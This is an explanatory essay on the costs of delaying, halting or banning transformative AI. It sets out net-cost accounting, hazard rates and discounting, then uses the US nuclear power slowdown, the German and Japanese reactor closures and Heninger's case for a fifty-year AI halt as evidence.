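# The costs of delaying or restricting transformative AI

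## What a delay costs and how the loss is counted

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Some people want governments or companies to slow or stop the development of such systems because they think it could end in disaster. Slowing or stopping may also mean losing lives that better medicine would have saved, economic output, protection against other dangers, and perhaps a very large future.

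The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Fortune (2023) quoted the line and asked about the lives that AI might end. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) responds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if nobody builds it, everyone still dies, of disease and old age. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that going without the technology deprives humanity of its benefits, while building it too fast is reckless. Both dangers can be real at once, so the dispute depends on how large each one is.

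### Delays, halts and bans

A delay postpones development, which later goes ahead. A halt stops it for decades, with no agreed date for resuming. A permanent ban stops it forever, whether or not anyone intended that. Most proposals from 2026 are for delays, though some are long. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, which would make their proposal a halt rather than a permanent ban.

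Bostrom describes two ways a delay can turn into a ban without anyone choosing one. First, people weigh an imminent danger far more heavily than a distant one, so when the agreed launch date comes they may postpone it, and then do the same at the next date. Second, the people with influence over the decision may always have good personal reasons to wait, because they are neither very old nor very sick. By the time they are old, others have taken their place. He thinks competition among developers would probably break such a cycle, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A pause in which the leading developer only uses up its lead is less likely to become a ban, because it ends when a competitor catches up.

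### Late or never

Suppose a cure for a common cancer arrives in 2050 instead of 2040. People who fall ill after 2050 lose nothing. Those who fall ill earlier and live until 2050 are sick for some years before they get well. Those who die in the 2040s never get the cure. Society as a whole gets the cure ten years late, but some of its members lose it permanently. Much of the disagreement about long delays arises because some people count the postponement and others count the permanent losses.

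A permanent ban forfeits everything that only advanced AI could have brought. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value, forfeits at least as much. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that failing to reach the universe's resources at all is far worse than reaching them late, because realistic delays last years or decades while the resources will last for billions of years. A permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe if most of the future's potential value can't be achieved without advanced AI.

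### The account of net cost

The opportunity cost of a restriction is the value of what would have happened without it, less the value of what happens with it. For a delay, this comes to a sum with three parts:

*net cost of waiting = benefits postponed or forfeited + harm from other causes during the wait − catastrophe risk removed by the wait*

The result counts against waiting if it is positive and for waiting if it is negative. The second part includes only harm that advanced AI would have prevented, since any other harm would happen with or without the delay.

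The numbers in this example are invented. A country of one million people can launch an advanced AI now or in ten years. The AI would bring medicine that prevents 2,000 deaths a year, so waiting ten years forfeits 20,000 lives. It would also remove another danger, such as an engineered plague, that has a 1 percent chance of killing everybody within the decade. Waiting therefore adds 10,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). But launching today has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody, and ten years of safety research would reduce this to 6 percent, avoiding 40,000 expected deaths. The net loss of life from waiting is 20,000 + 10,000 − 40,000, or −10,000, so the country should wait.

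It should not wait forever, because each year of waiting reduces the risk by less than the year before. The fall from 10 to 6 percent corresponds to a rate of safety progress of 5 percent a year, meaning that each year of waiting cuts the remaining risk of the launch by 5 percent. The first year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which saves 5,000 lives in expectation, while a year's delay loses 3,000. After ten years, another year lowers the risk by only about 0.3 points, which saves about as many lives as the delay loses.

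| Invented example, in expected lives | First ten years | Second ten years | First ten years, safety progress of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits forfeited | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Harm from other causes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Catastrophe risk removed | −40,000 | −24,000 | −18,000 |
| Net cost of waiting | −10,000 | +6,000 | +12,000 |

If safety work is slower, as in the last column, even the first ten years of delay are a mistake. The calculation leaves out the chance that the launch goes wrong and nobody gets the medicine, so a stricter version would count slightly fewer than 20,000 lives in the first row. It also assumes that waiting makes the launch safer. Bostrom lists ways it might not. For example, if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, ending the pause could bring a sudden leap in AI that is riskier than steady progress would have been. The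 third part of the account would then be a further cost.

### Yearly risks and one-off risks

The risk of plague in the example builds up over time. To compare such risks over different periods, analysts use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.99, and the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance that the event happens within the century is therefore about 63 percent. It is less than 100 percent because each year's 1 percent applies only if the event has not already happened. In general, a yearly hazard *h* gives a cumulative risk of 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ over *n* years.

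Over ten years, the same yearly hazard of 1 percent gives a cumulative risk of a little under 10 percent, and over five centuries more than 99 percent. A society without advanced AI may thus get by tolerably for a decade or two and still have poor long-run prospects. This holds only if the hazard stays roughly constant. If it starts at 1 percent but falls by a twentieth each year because the society is slowly learning to manage its dangers, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 18 percent, however long the wait. Anyone who argues that a long halt must end badly therefore has to explain why the yearly hazard would not fall.

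Background risk, or base-rate risk, is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI. Transition risk is the one-off chance that launching advanced AI ends in catastrophe. A delay exposes people to background risk for longer in the hope of reducing transition risk. A permanent ban avoids transition risk completely, but background risk continues. Background risk can include risks from weaker AI. Bostrom points out that specialised systems might spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war. If so, the years just before advanced AI would be an especially dangerous time to stop.

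### Preferences about risk and time

If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching has the better expected result as long as the transition risk is below a threshold called the break-even risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful launch would make people's remaining lives worth four times as much as they would be without it. If the transition risk is *p*, launching has an expected value of 4 × (1 − *p*), compared with 1 for never launching, so the break-even risk is 75 percent.

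Few people would take that gamble. Bostrom gives the case of a coin flip that doubles a person's remaining lifespan on heads and kills them at once on tails. The flip leaves their expected lifespan unchanged, but most people would refuse it. The faster additional gains lose value to someone, the more risk averse they are, and the less willing to gamble what they have. If a fourfold gain feels only twice as good, the break-even risk in the earlier example drops from 75 to 50 percent. How risk averse people should be about very long lives is an open question. Bostrom noted in 2003 that extra money soon stops making the rich much happier, but he doubted that extra years of health and greater mental powers must lose their value in the same way.

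The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a benefit counts for less because it comes later. At 2 percent a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and one a century away for about 14 percent. A high rate greatly reduces the weight given to the distant benefits of advanced AI, but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of a launch next year. A person may discount later benefits because she might not live to enjoy them, but as Bostrom points out, a calculation that already includes deaths during the wait would count that reason twice. The remaining reason is a plain preference for sooner over later, which utilitarians commonly reject when the benefits go to other people.

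### Whose losses count

The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is terrible because it cuts short existing lives. The impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people, so extinction also destroys everything later generations would have had.

Suppose that a hundred more generations of a million people each will live in the invented country if no catastrophe happens. The new medicine still saves 2,000 lives for each year sooner it arrives, but the loss from a catastrophe is now about a hundred times as large. Deaths from ordinary disease therefore barely affect the result, which depends almost entirely on how transition risk compares with background risk. Waiting is then worthwhile for about thirty years instead of ten, and it stops being worthwhile only because the plague adds as much risk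 each year as the safety research removes.

Person-affecting calculations do not all favour speed, because a catastrophe would also kill people alive today. The result depends on who those people are. For example, a ten-year delay may deprive an eighty-year-old of her only chance of a cure but make little difference to a twenty-year-old.

### What would otherwise have happened

The loss from a restriction is the difference between the future with it and the future without it. Both sides are tempted to compare their preferred future with the present instead, but the present won't last either way. Without a restriction, advanced AI might still take decades to arrive, and its benefits would start only then. With one, ordinary medicine would keep improving, and every cure doctors found without advanced AI would reduce the loss from the delay. Nuclear power after the 1970s needs the same comparison,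 because the loss depends on which power stations ran in place of the reactors that nobody built.

If one country stops developing advanced AI and another carries on, the technology may still arrive at nearly the same time, but from a less careful developer. Partly for this reason, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he wants to slow down. He also objects to treating the danger as a matter of fixed odds, because it depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. Transition risk can fall through better work as well as longer waiting, so the account should credit a delay only with the reduction in risk that would not have happened without it.

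How soon unrestricted development would produce advanced AI is uncertain. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with wide uncertainty. Naam counters in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data show AI doing far less in real research than benchmarks suggest. Some slowing has already begun. Business Standard reports in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and that OpenAI, its main rival, paused work on its most capable models in September.

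The loss also depends on which systems a restriction covers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, but the company wants to keep building smarter AI in the meantime. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at the frontier, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under rules like these, a hospital could keep its software for reading scans, and a drug company could keep its programs for designing molecules. Delay would then forgo only the benefits that the permitted systems cannot provide. If those systems could provide three quarters of the new medicine in the invented country, ten years of waiting would lose 5,000 lives instead of 20,000, and the second decade of waiting would also be worthwhile.

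Much of the cost of a narrow restriction depends on how much specialised AI can supply, which is a factual question. Bostrom says such systems might produce effective treatments for ageing, and that this could justify a much longer wait. He does not expect this soon, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then take years more to reach most patients. He also warns that badly drafted rules could slow useful applications while leaving the dangerous systems untouched.

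## Nuclear power after the 1970s

Nuclear power is the precedent that people most often cite against slowing AI. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s, then stopped, and the country went on burning coal. Enough time has passed for researchers to estimate how much harm the slowdown did.

### The forecasts and the outcome

In 1974 reactors supplied about 5 percent of American electricity. *Power Produced by Nuclear Fission Reactors*, a technical survey from that year, cites an estimate that by 2000 reactors would supply at least as much as fossil fuels. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that promoted nuclear power and at first also regulated it, had projected in 1973 that the share would reach 55.8 percent by 2000. Its earlier projections were even higher, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts,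 a group that researches the future of AI. The actual share reached about 20 percent in the late 1980s and has stayed there.

Forecasts of capacity were just as far off. A large reactor has a capacity of roughly one gigawatt. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, forecasts of American capacity for 1980 rose from 40 to 151 gigawatts and then dropped to 102 by 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was a little over 50. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that the Atomic Energy Commission's lowest forecast for 2000 was 850 gigawatts in 1974, and that its successor agency cut this to 625 a year later. In 1979, *Questions on the Future of Nuclear Power*, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, forecast 340 gigawatts for 2000, or at most 152 if the government issued no more permits. Actual capacity in 2000 was just under 100 gigawatts, after utilities abandoned plants for which they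 already held permits.

New nuclear projects stopped in the United States in the late 1970s, but utilities went on to finish dozens of reactors they had already begun. The slowest, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, took from 1973 to 2016. These older projects hid the effect of the halt for another two decades, as American nuclear output tripled from about 250 terawatt-hours a year in 1980 to about 750 in 2000 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). AI Impacts opens with the common claim that the country built no nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023, then corrects it in a footnote. Those dates mark the start of work on Shearon Harris in North Carolina and the completion of Vogtle 3 in Georgia, which builders began only in 2013.

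### Why construction stopped

People who blame regulation can point to a rise in costs. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor regulation in 1975, kept tightening its safety rules, and the worst changes came while plants were already under construction. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists wanted this result or the commission simply had no incentive to care if anyone built a plant.

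In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide up to then. Earlier studies had mostly looked at the United States and France. Costs rose steeply in the United States but much more gently in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell. They conclude that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. If they are right, something about the United States, rather than the growing size and complexity of reactors, must explain the American increase, and regulation is an obvious candidate.

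In a reply to the study, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) accuse it of cherry-picking and object that it includes early experimental and demonstration reactors, which are a poor guide to the costs of commercial plants. They also reject Lovering and her co-authors' use of overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if builders could finish it in a single night and so paid no interest. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues (2017) make a similar complaint in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, because a measure that excludes interest also leaves out most of the damage from delays.

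A nuclear plant earns nothing until it is finished, so interest during construction can add a lot to its cost. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost (its cost excluding interest) of $1 billion, spent evenly over the construction period. If construction takes six years and the interest rate is 5 percent, the finished plant costs about $1.16 billion. Twelve years at 5 percent raises that to $1.36 billion, and six years at 12 percent raises it to $1.43 billion. Twelve years at 12 percent raises it to $2.13 billion. American utilities paid more than 12 percent in the early 1980s, when their projects were running years late. A safety rule that added a year of work was therefore much more expensive in 1981 than the same rule would have been in 1965, and the added cost cannot be cleanly divided between regulation and interest rates.

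*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, is the most detailed work on American costs, which it breaks down by component. Later plants of a standard design cost more than the first one, the reverse of what usually happens in manufacturing. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as the supervision of labour, rather than from the reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of this. At recent plants, workers completed tasks at as little as a thirteenth of the rate the industry had expected. These results suggest that regulation was not the only cause of rising costs, but it may account for some of the soft costs too, because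 supervisors and engineers spend much of their time on inspections, documents and rework, some of which the rules require.

Utilities also turned out not to need most of the plants. Electricity use had grown by 7 percent a year for half a century, doubling every decade. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Last Stage of Rapid Electrification* (1975) pointed out that this growth had stalled for the past two years. The government's report on 1974, reproduced in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, attributes the stall to unexpected economic developments. Forecasters were slow to accept that growth had slowed. Lane's *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (1977) predicted that the country would generate 6,200 terawatt-hours in 2000, up from 1,901 in 1975, with 4,160 of them from reactors. The actual total for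 2000 was about 3,800 from all sources.

Reactor orders began to decline before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, though the accident probably helped to make the decline last. Orders had peaked in 1973, and in 1975 and 1976 utilities cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, while nearly two thirds opposed it by 1984. It also cites statistical work in which Three Mile Island is associated with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and in which countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build a plant after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. These before-and-after comparisons probably overstate the effect of the accidents, because they also capture other changes,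 such as the collapse in oil prices in 1986, which removed one of the main reasons for building reactors.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) provides better evidence that Chernobyl mattered. It finds that the slowdown after the accident happened mostly in democracies. Cheap oil and high interest rates affected dictatorships too, so the difference suggests that public opinion and lobbying played a part.

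The French case makes it hard to accept any single cause. France also had large protests, faced the same expensive credit in the same decade, and saw the same accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, yet it now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. The country had hardly any oil, and its government launched the nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate. The best explanation of the American case is probably that weak demand and expensive credit ended the ordering boom, that changing rules and badly run building sites made the remaining projects ruinously expensive, and that the accidents then destroyed any political will to fix these problems. If so, the United States would have more reactors under a friendlier regulator, but they would supply nowhere near 55.8 percent of its electricity.

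### Estimates of the loss

AI Impacts estimates what the United States loses each year because new reactors are so expensive there. It supposes that a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours, switches to nuclear power. It assumes that sensible rules would make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than electricity from coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Counting air pollution and accidents, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, natural gas about 3 and nuclear power about 0.03, so replacing coal would avert about 20,000 deaths a year and replacing gas about 2,000. At the official American figure of $51 per ton of carbon emissions, the climate benefit would be worth another $30 billion a year if nuclear power replaced coal, or $20 billion if it replaced gas.

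The weakest step is the assumed saving of $20 a megawatt-hour. One source for it is an advocate of nuclear power who thinks that reactors could produce electricity for as little as $30 a megawatt-hour, against $50 for coal. As a check, AI Impacts starts from an estimate of $150 for a new American plant, assumes that construction makes up four fifths of that, and divides the construction part by four because South Korea builds plants much more cheaply. The result is $60, which is less than most estimates for coal but similar to those for gas. If gas is the alternative, the $16 billion saving disappears and only the benefits to health and climate remain. The check also relies on South Korean construction costs, and critics of Lovering's study have questioned whether those figures are reliable.

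The United States generated about 3,800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000. If reactors had supplied 55.8 percent of it, as projected in 1973, they would have produced about 2,120 terawatt-hours, about 1,370 more than the actual 750 or so. If coal plants made up that difference, at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, they caused about 34,000 deaths that year.

Assuming that nuclear power would have replaced coal is least favourable to its critics, and other assumptions give much lower death tolls. Using the death rate for gas gives about 4,100 deaths, but gas plants produced only about 600 terawatt-hours in 2000, so the extra reactors could not have replaced gas alone. If they had replaced all the gas first and then some of the coal, they would have averted about 21,000 deaths. Cheap nuclear power might also have led people to use more electricity, and any extra output that went to new uses would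 not have displaced coal or averted deaths from pollution.

| What 1,370 extra terawatt-hours of nuclear power would have done in 2000 | Deaths averted that year |
|---|---|
| Replaced coal only | 34,000 |
| Replaced all gas, then coal | 21,000 |
| Replaced coal with half, met new demand with the other half | 17,000 |
| Replaced gas only (more gas than the country burned for power in 2000) | 4,100 |
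| Met new demand only | 0 |

The projected share has to be applied to the electricity people actually used. Using Lane's 4,160 terawatt-hours directly gives 3,400 extra terawatt-hours and 85,000 deaths, but all the country's fossil-fuel plants generated only about 2,700 terawatt-hours in 2000, so there was not that much pollution to prevent.

The death rate for coal has also changed over time. Henneman and colleagues (2023), in *Mortality Risk from United States Coal Electricity Generation*, matched emissions from individual plants to the records of older Americans. They attribute about 43,000 deaths a year between 1999 and 2007 to fine particles from coal plants, or roughly 22 per terawatt-hour, which supports the rate in the table. By 2020, after utilities had closed the dirtiest plants and put filters on many others, the toll had fallen to about 1,600 a year, or about 2 per terawatt-hour.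 AI Impacts' present-day figure of 20,000 deaths is therefore probably about ten times too high for the United States, even if every extra reactor replaced coal. Most of the loss occurred between about 1980 and 2010.

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, calculate that reactors worldwide prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, assuming that coal would have replaced almost all of their output. They estimate that nuclear power could prevent between 420,000 and 7.04 million more deaths by 2050, depending mostly on whether it replaces gas or coal. The historical figure covers only reactors that operated, so it does not estimate the harm caused by the slowdown in nuclear power.

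*Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Lang 2017) estimates the harm caused by the slowdown. Until the late 1960s, nuclear power became cheaper with each doubling of capacity, and construction was accelerating. Lang estimates that if both trends had continued, nuclear power in 2015 would have cost about a tenth of what it did, and the additional reactors would by then have replaced between 69,000 and 186,000 terawatt-hours of electricity from coal and gas, averting up to 9.5 million deaths. This is best read as an upper bound, because the early trend rests on a small number of plants, some of which manufacturers sold at a loss to win customers, and few technologies sustain their first decade's rate of progress for another forty years. Dividing the 9.5 million deaths by the 186,000 terawatt-hours also gives 51 deaths per terawatt-hour, about twice the rate that AI Impacts uses for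 coal alone.

Makarin, Qian and Wang estimate that the decline in reactor construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of about 318 million expected years of life worldwide through more air pollution, including 141 million in the United States. The American figure is difficult to accept in full because utilities there had stopped ordering reactors eight years before the accident. Chernobyl, in 1986, can explain only why they did not start again.

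### Two countries that switched reactors off

All of these estimates require guessing how decades of history would have gone differently. Germany and Japan offer a more direct test, because both closed working reactors soon after the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which a tsunami caused meltdowns at a Japanese plant. Researchers could then observe which power sources replaced the reactors.

Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity soon after the 2011 Fukushima accident and the rest by April 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the first round of closures. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from power plants and used it to estimate how each plant would have run had the reactors stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. According to AI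 Impacts' summary of the results, the closures raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, did $1.8 billion of climate damage and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. They also avoided about $0.2 billion in costs from nuclear waste and accident risk.

The total is uncertain. The first version of the study, from 2019, put the net cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from deaths. The published version puts it between €3 billion and €8 billion. Even at the lower end, the cost is many times the benefit. To justify it, Germans would have had to believe that a serious accident was far more likely, or would be far worse, than standard estimates suggest.

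After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and replaced them with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) finds that people used less electricity as a result and that more of them died in very cold weather. The first version, from 2019, attributes at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices in 21 large cities, which hold 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country fared similarly, the total was about 4,600. The evacuation around Fukushima caused about 1,200 deaths, and the government has confirmed one death from radiation.

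The Japanese result complicates the last row of the table above. Unused electricity causes no pollution, but when people use less because they cannot afford it, some of them sit in cold homes. Lower demand in the United States after 1973 did harm mainly to the extent that it came from high bills rather than from better appliances and a changing economy.

Germany and Japan closed reactors that already existed, which is the most expensive way to give up nuclear power. The owners had already paid for construction, and existing coal plants could replace the lost output immediately. A country that never builds a reactor can spend the money on something else and plan for other sources of power. The German and Japanese figures therefore show that a sudden stop can kill more people than it protects, but they cannot simply be scaled up to estimate the effect of forty years of not building American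 plants.

### Attempts to start again

The slowdown in nuclear power would have been only a delay if the United States could resume where it stopped. Attempts at a revival suggest that it partly can with old reactors, but much less so with new ones.

Many of the recent projects reopen closed plants to supply electricity to technology companies' data centres. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner, Constellation, had closed in 2019. Google made a similar agreement in October 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which closed in 2020. Its owner hopes to restart it in 2029. In January 2026 Meta announced deals with three companies for up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, partly from existing plants and partly from new designs. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications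 for new reactors within eighteen months, and set targets of ten large reactors under construction by 2030 and 400 gigawatts of capacity by 2050, about four times the current level.

The old plants came first because their electricity is cheaper. AI Impacts cites 2020 estimates from the investment bank Lazard that electricity from an existing reactor costs about $29 a megawatt-hour, while electricity from a new one costs $129 to $198. Electricity from large solar farms costs $29 to $42. Vogtle, the only recent American project to be completed, cost about $35 billion for two reactors, more than double the original estimate, and finished about seven years late. Builders no longer had the experienced crews and suppliers of earlier programmes. Issuing a permit within eighteen months saves time at the start of a project, but it does not prevent construction delays such as workers taking thirteen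 times as long as planned.

Rival technologies have also advanced. The economist Quiggin (2023) notes that the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as its entire nuclear capacity, while new reactors barely kept pace with closures. Comparing capacity overstates solar's output, since a panel produces perhaps a fifth of its rated output on average and an American reactor about 90 percent. Even so, each year's new solar panels could produce as much electricity as roughly ninety large reactors. The economics blogger Noah Smith wishes the United States had built many more reactors in the 1980s and 1990s, but argues in *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* that solar and batteries have improved so much that nuclear power now has only a niche role.

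Smith's argument implies that the slowdown will do less harm in the future, because clean electricity is now available from other sources, but it doesn't change the harm to people who breathed coal smoke in 1990. It also implies that the United States may never build the reactors it once planned, even if every restriction is removed. The country never banned nuclear power, but the technology may have permanently lost most of its expected role there.

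### Nuclear power as a warning against caution

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, treats the history of nuclear power as proof that caution kills. He calls fission a "silver bullet" for clean energy and says that President Nixon was right in 1973 to want 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. He blames the failure to build them on the precautionary principle, which says, roughly, that regulators should hold back a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. On AI he goes further, describing deaths as "a form of murder" if they could have been averted by an AI that was prevented from existing. In *The axis of US decline*, the commentator James Pethokoukis similarly presents opposition to AI and data centres as the successor to opposition to reactors.

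The 1,000 plants are a poor benchmark. If each had a capacity of one gigawatt and ran 70 percent of the time, they would have generated about 6,100 terawatt-hours in 2000, which is 60 percent more electricity than Americans used from all sources. A free market would not have built them. Quiggin also accuses Andreessen of ignoring solar power, the best recent example of the progress he celebrates, which grew with generous government support before markets took over. Neither objection justifies defending coal by default, since the death toll from pollution is large under most of the assumptions in the table. Regulators and the public gave too little weight to the steady, dispersed harm of pollution compared with the rare, dramatic harm of a nuclear accident. They could make the same mistake with AI, because nobody will be able to identify the patients who died because a drug came late.

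Just Security draws a different lesson from this history than Andreessen does. It argues that accidents turned the public against nuclear power, and that the surest way to lose the benefits of AI would be to let a comparable disaster happen. On this view, money spent on safety in advance protects progress. The American case weakens the argument, because the boom in reactor orders ended before Three Mile Island. The argument fits Germany much better, because the government there reversed its policy within months of Fukushima. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts concludes from the American case that society gets by without a stalled technology.

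The blogger Scott Alexander accepts most of the case against the antinuclear movement. He wrote in 2023 that going ahead at full speed might have meant one or two more Chernobyls, but would have prevented tens of thousands of deaths a year from pollution. He still doesn't think the same argument applies to AI, and compares the choice to a series of bets. Suppose you can bet any part of your money on a coin flip, double or nothing, and you guess right 75 percent of the time. Every dollar you bet returns $1.50 on average, so staking everything each time maximises your average winnings, but after five flips you have a 76 percent chance of having nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets, you would stake only half your money each time. Alexander thinks a civilisation should take nearly every good bet on technology if it could recover from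 losing. If it tries ten technologies like nuclear power and half go wrong, some people die in accidents and everyone else is better off, but if each of the ten has an even chance of killing everybody, its chance of surviving them all is 1 in 1,024.

His argument works only if developing AI puts everything at risk. Developers release their systems in steps, and if each failure were small enough to learn from, AI would belong in the same category as nuclear power. Critics of the comparison add that refusing to develop AI is also a large bet, since background risk continues. The Kelly rule is also less decisive than it seems, because it is the best policy only for someone who values each doubling of wealth equally. But the central point, that a society can correct its mistakes about reactors but could not correct an extinction, doesn't depend on that rule.

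Even with a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl every ten years, the larger American nuclear programme would have killed far fewer people than coal. A United Nations forum estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl would eventually kill about 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, while critics who included all of Europe estimated up to 60,000. One such disaster every ten years would therefore have meant an average of 400 to 6,000 deaths a year, compared with 34,000 from coal in 2000 and 4,100 from gas. Nuclear power would have been safer than gas on the lower estimate but more deadly on the higher one. This comparison leaves out the spread of nuclear weapons, which AI Impacts lists among the drawbacks of nuclear power and which is the only way a reactor programme could lead to a global catastrophe. That risk had little bearing on the American decision, since the United States already had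 nuclear weapons.

The corresponding sum for AI has no such ceiling. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, which is more than two thousand years of the coal deaths in the worst row of the table. Engineers could estimate the danger of reactors from decades of operation and a handful of accidents, and even the worst accident was not a global catastrophe. The record of nuclear power gives good reason to distrust regulators who count only the harms they might be blamed for, but it provides no evidence about whether the chance of AI killing everyone is 1 percent, 10 percent or nearly zero.

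## A fifty-year halt to AI while other progress continues

The United States never built most of the nuclear reactors it had planned, and it managed without them. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argued in 2023 that the world could probably also manage without advanced AI, at least for about fifty years.

### The view from 1978

American nuclear construction stalled for 45 years after 1978 because regulators made reactors too expensive to build, while growth and invention continued in other industries. Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that this stall was coming. Reactors were supposed to be the power source of the future, so the listener would probably expect something terrible, such as a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. They might even guess that a world government had taken over nuclear technology, as Bertrand Russell had called for in 1961. None of this happened,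 and Heninger thinks the 45 years were hardly a catastrophe, though he accepts that the economy probably grew more slowly than it would have with more nuclear power.

Heninger thinks people who expect disaster from a long halt to AI are making the listener's mistake. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2022 that the alternative to making AI go well is to "wait for the asteroid to hit", and Scott Alexander, who thinks a century without AI would probably end in death or serious decline. Heninger thinks a dull future is more likely, in which rules stifle one field while progress continues in others. If he is right, later generations would live fairly well without AI, and there is less reason to take a large risk now for their sake.

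One reader objected that the essay confuses what a future without AI would be evidence of with what a decision to stop AI would cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI arrives by 2075 in ninety out of a hundred possible futures. In seven of the others, a war or plague has wrecked industry, and in the remaining three, ordinary rules have stopped AI. Someone who learned only that there was no AI in 2075 should be alarmed, because the chance of a disaster would be seven in ten. But a government that imposed the rules would be choosing one of the three futures without such a disaster. The listener in 1978 could likewise have been right to find the news alarming, even though it was no argument against strict rules for reactors.

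This distinction helps Heninger's case, but it doesn't refute most of his opponents, who make claims about causes. Alexander thinks existing problems would get worse without new technology to solve them. Others think enforcing the halt would itself cause the damage.

### One industry or an input to all of them

Heninger suspects that people in the San Francisco Bay Area overrate AI because they live among software companies, just as people in Detroit in 1950 probably overrated cars. He points out that the information sector, including traditional media, makes up only about 5.5 percent of the American economy. He expects plenty of progress without AI, and is particularly excited about nuclear fusion and space colonisation.

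An industry's present size is a poor guide to how much harm a halt would do, however. Electricity is also a small part of the economy, yet the rest of the economy depends on it. The nuclear slowdown was tolerable because coal and gas plants produced the same electricity. The substitute for advanced AI is human labour, including that of scientists, and its supply is limited. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, notes that many economic models predict enormous growth from AI because it would greatly expand the supply of labour. A halt would therefore hold back medicine, energy and materials research at the same time.

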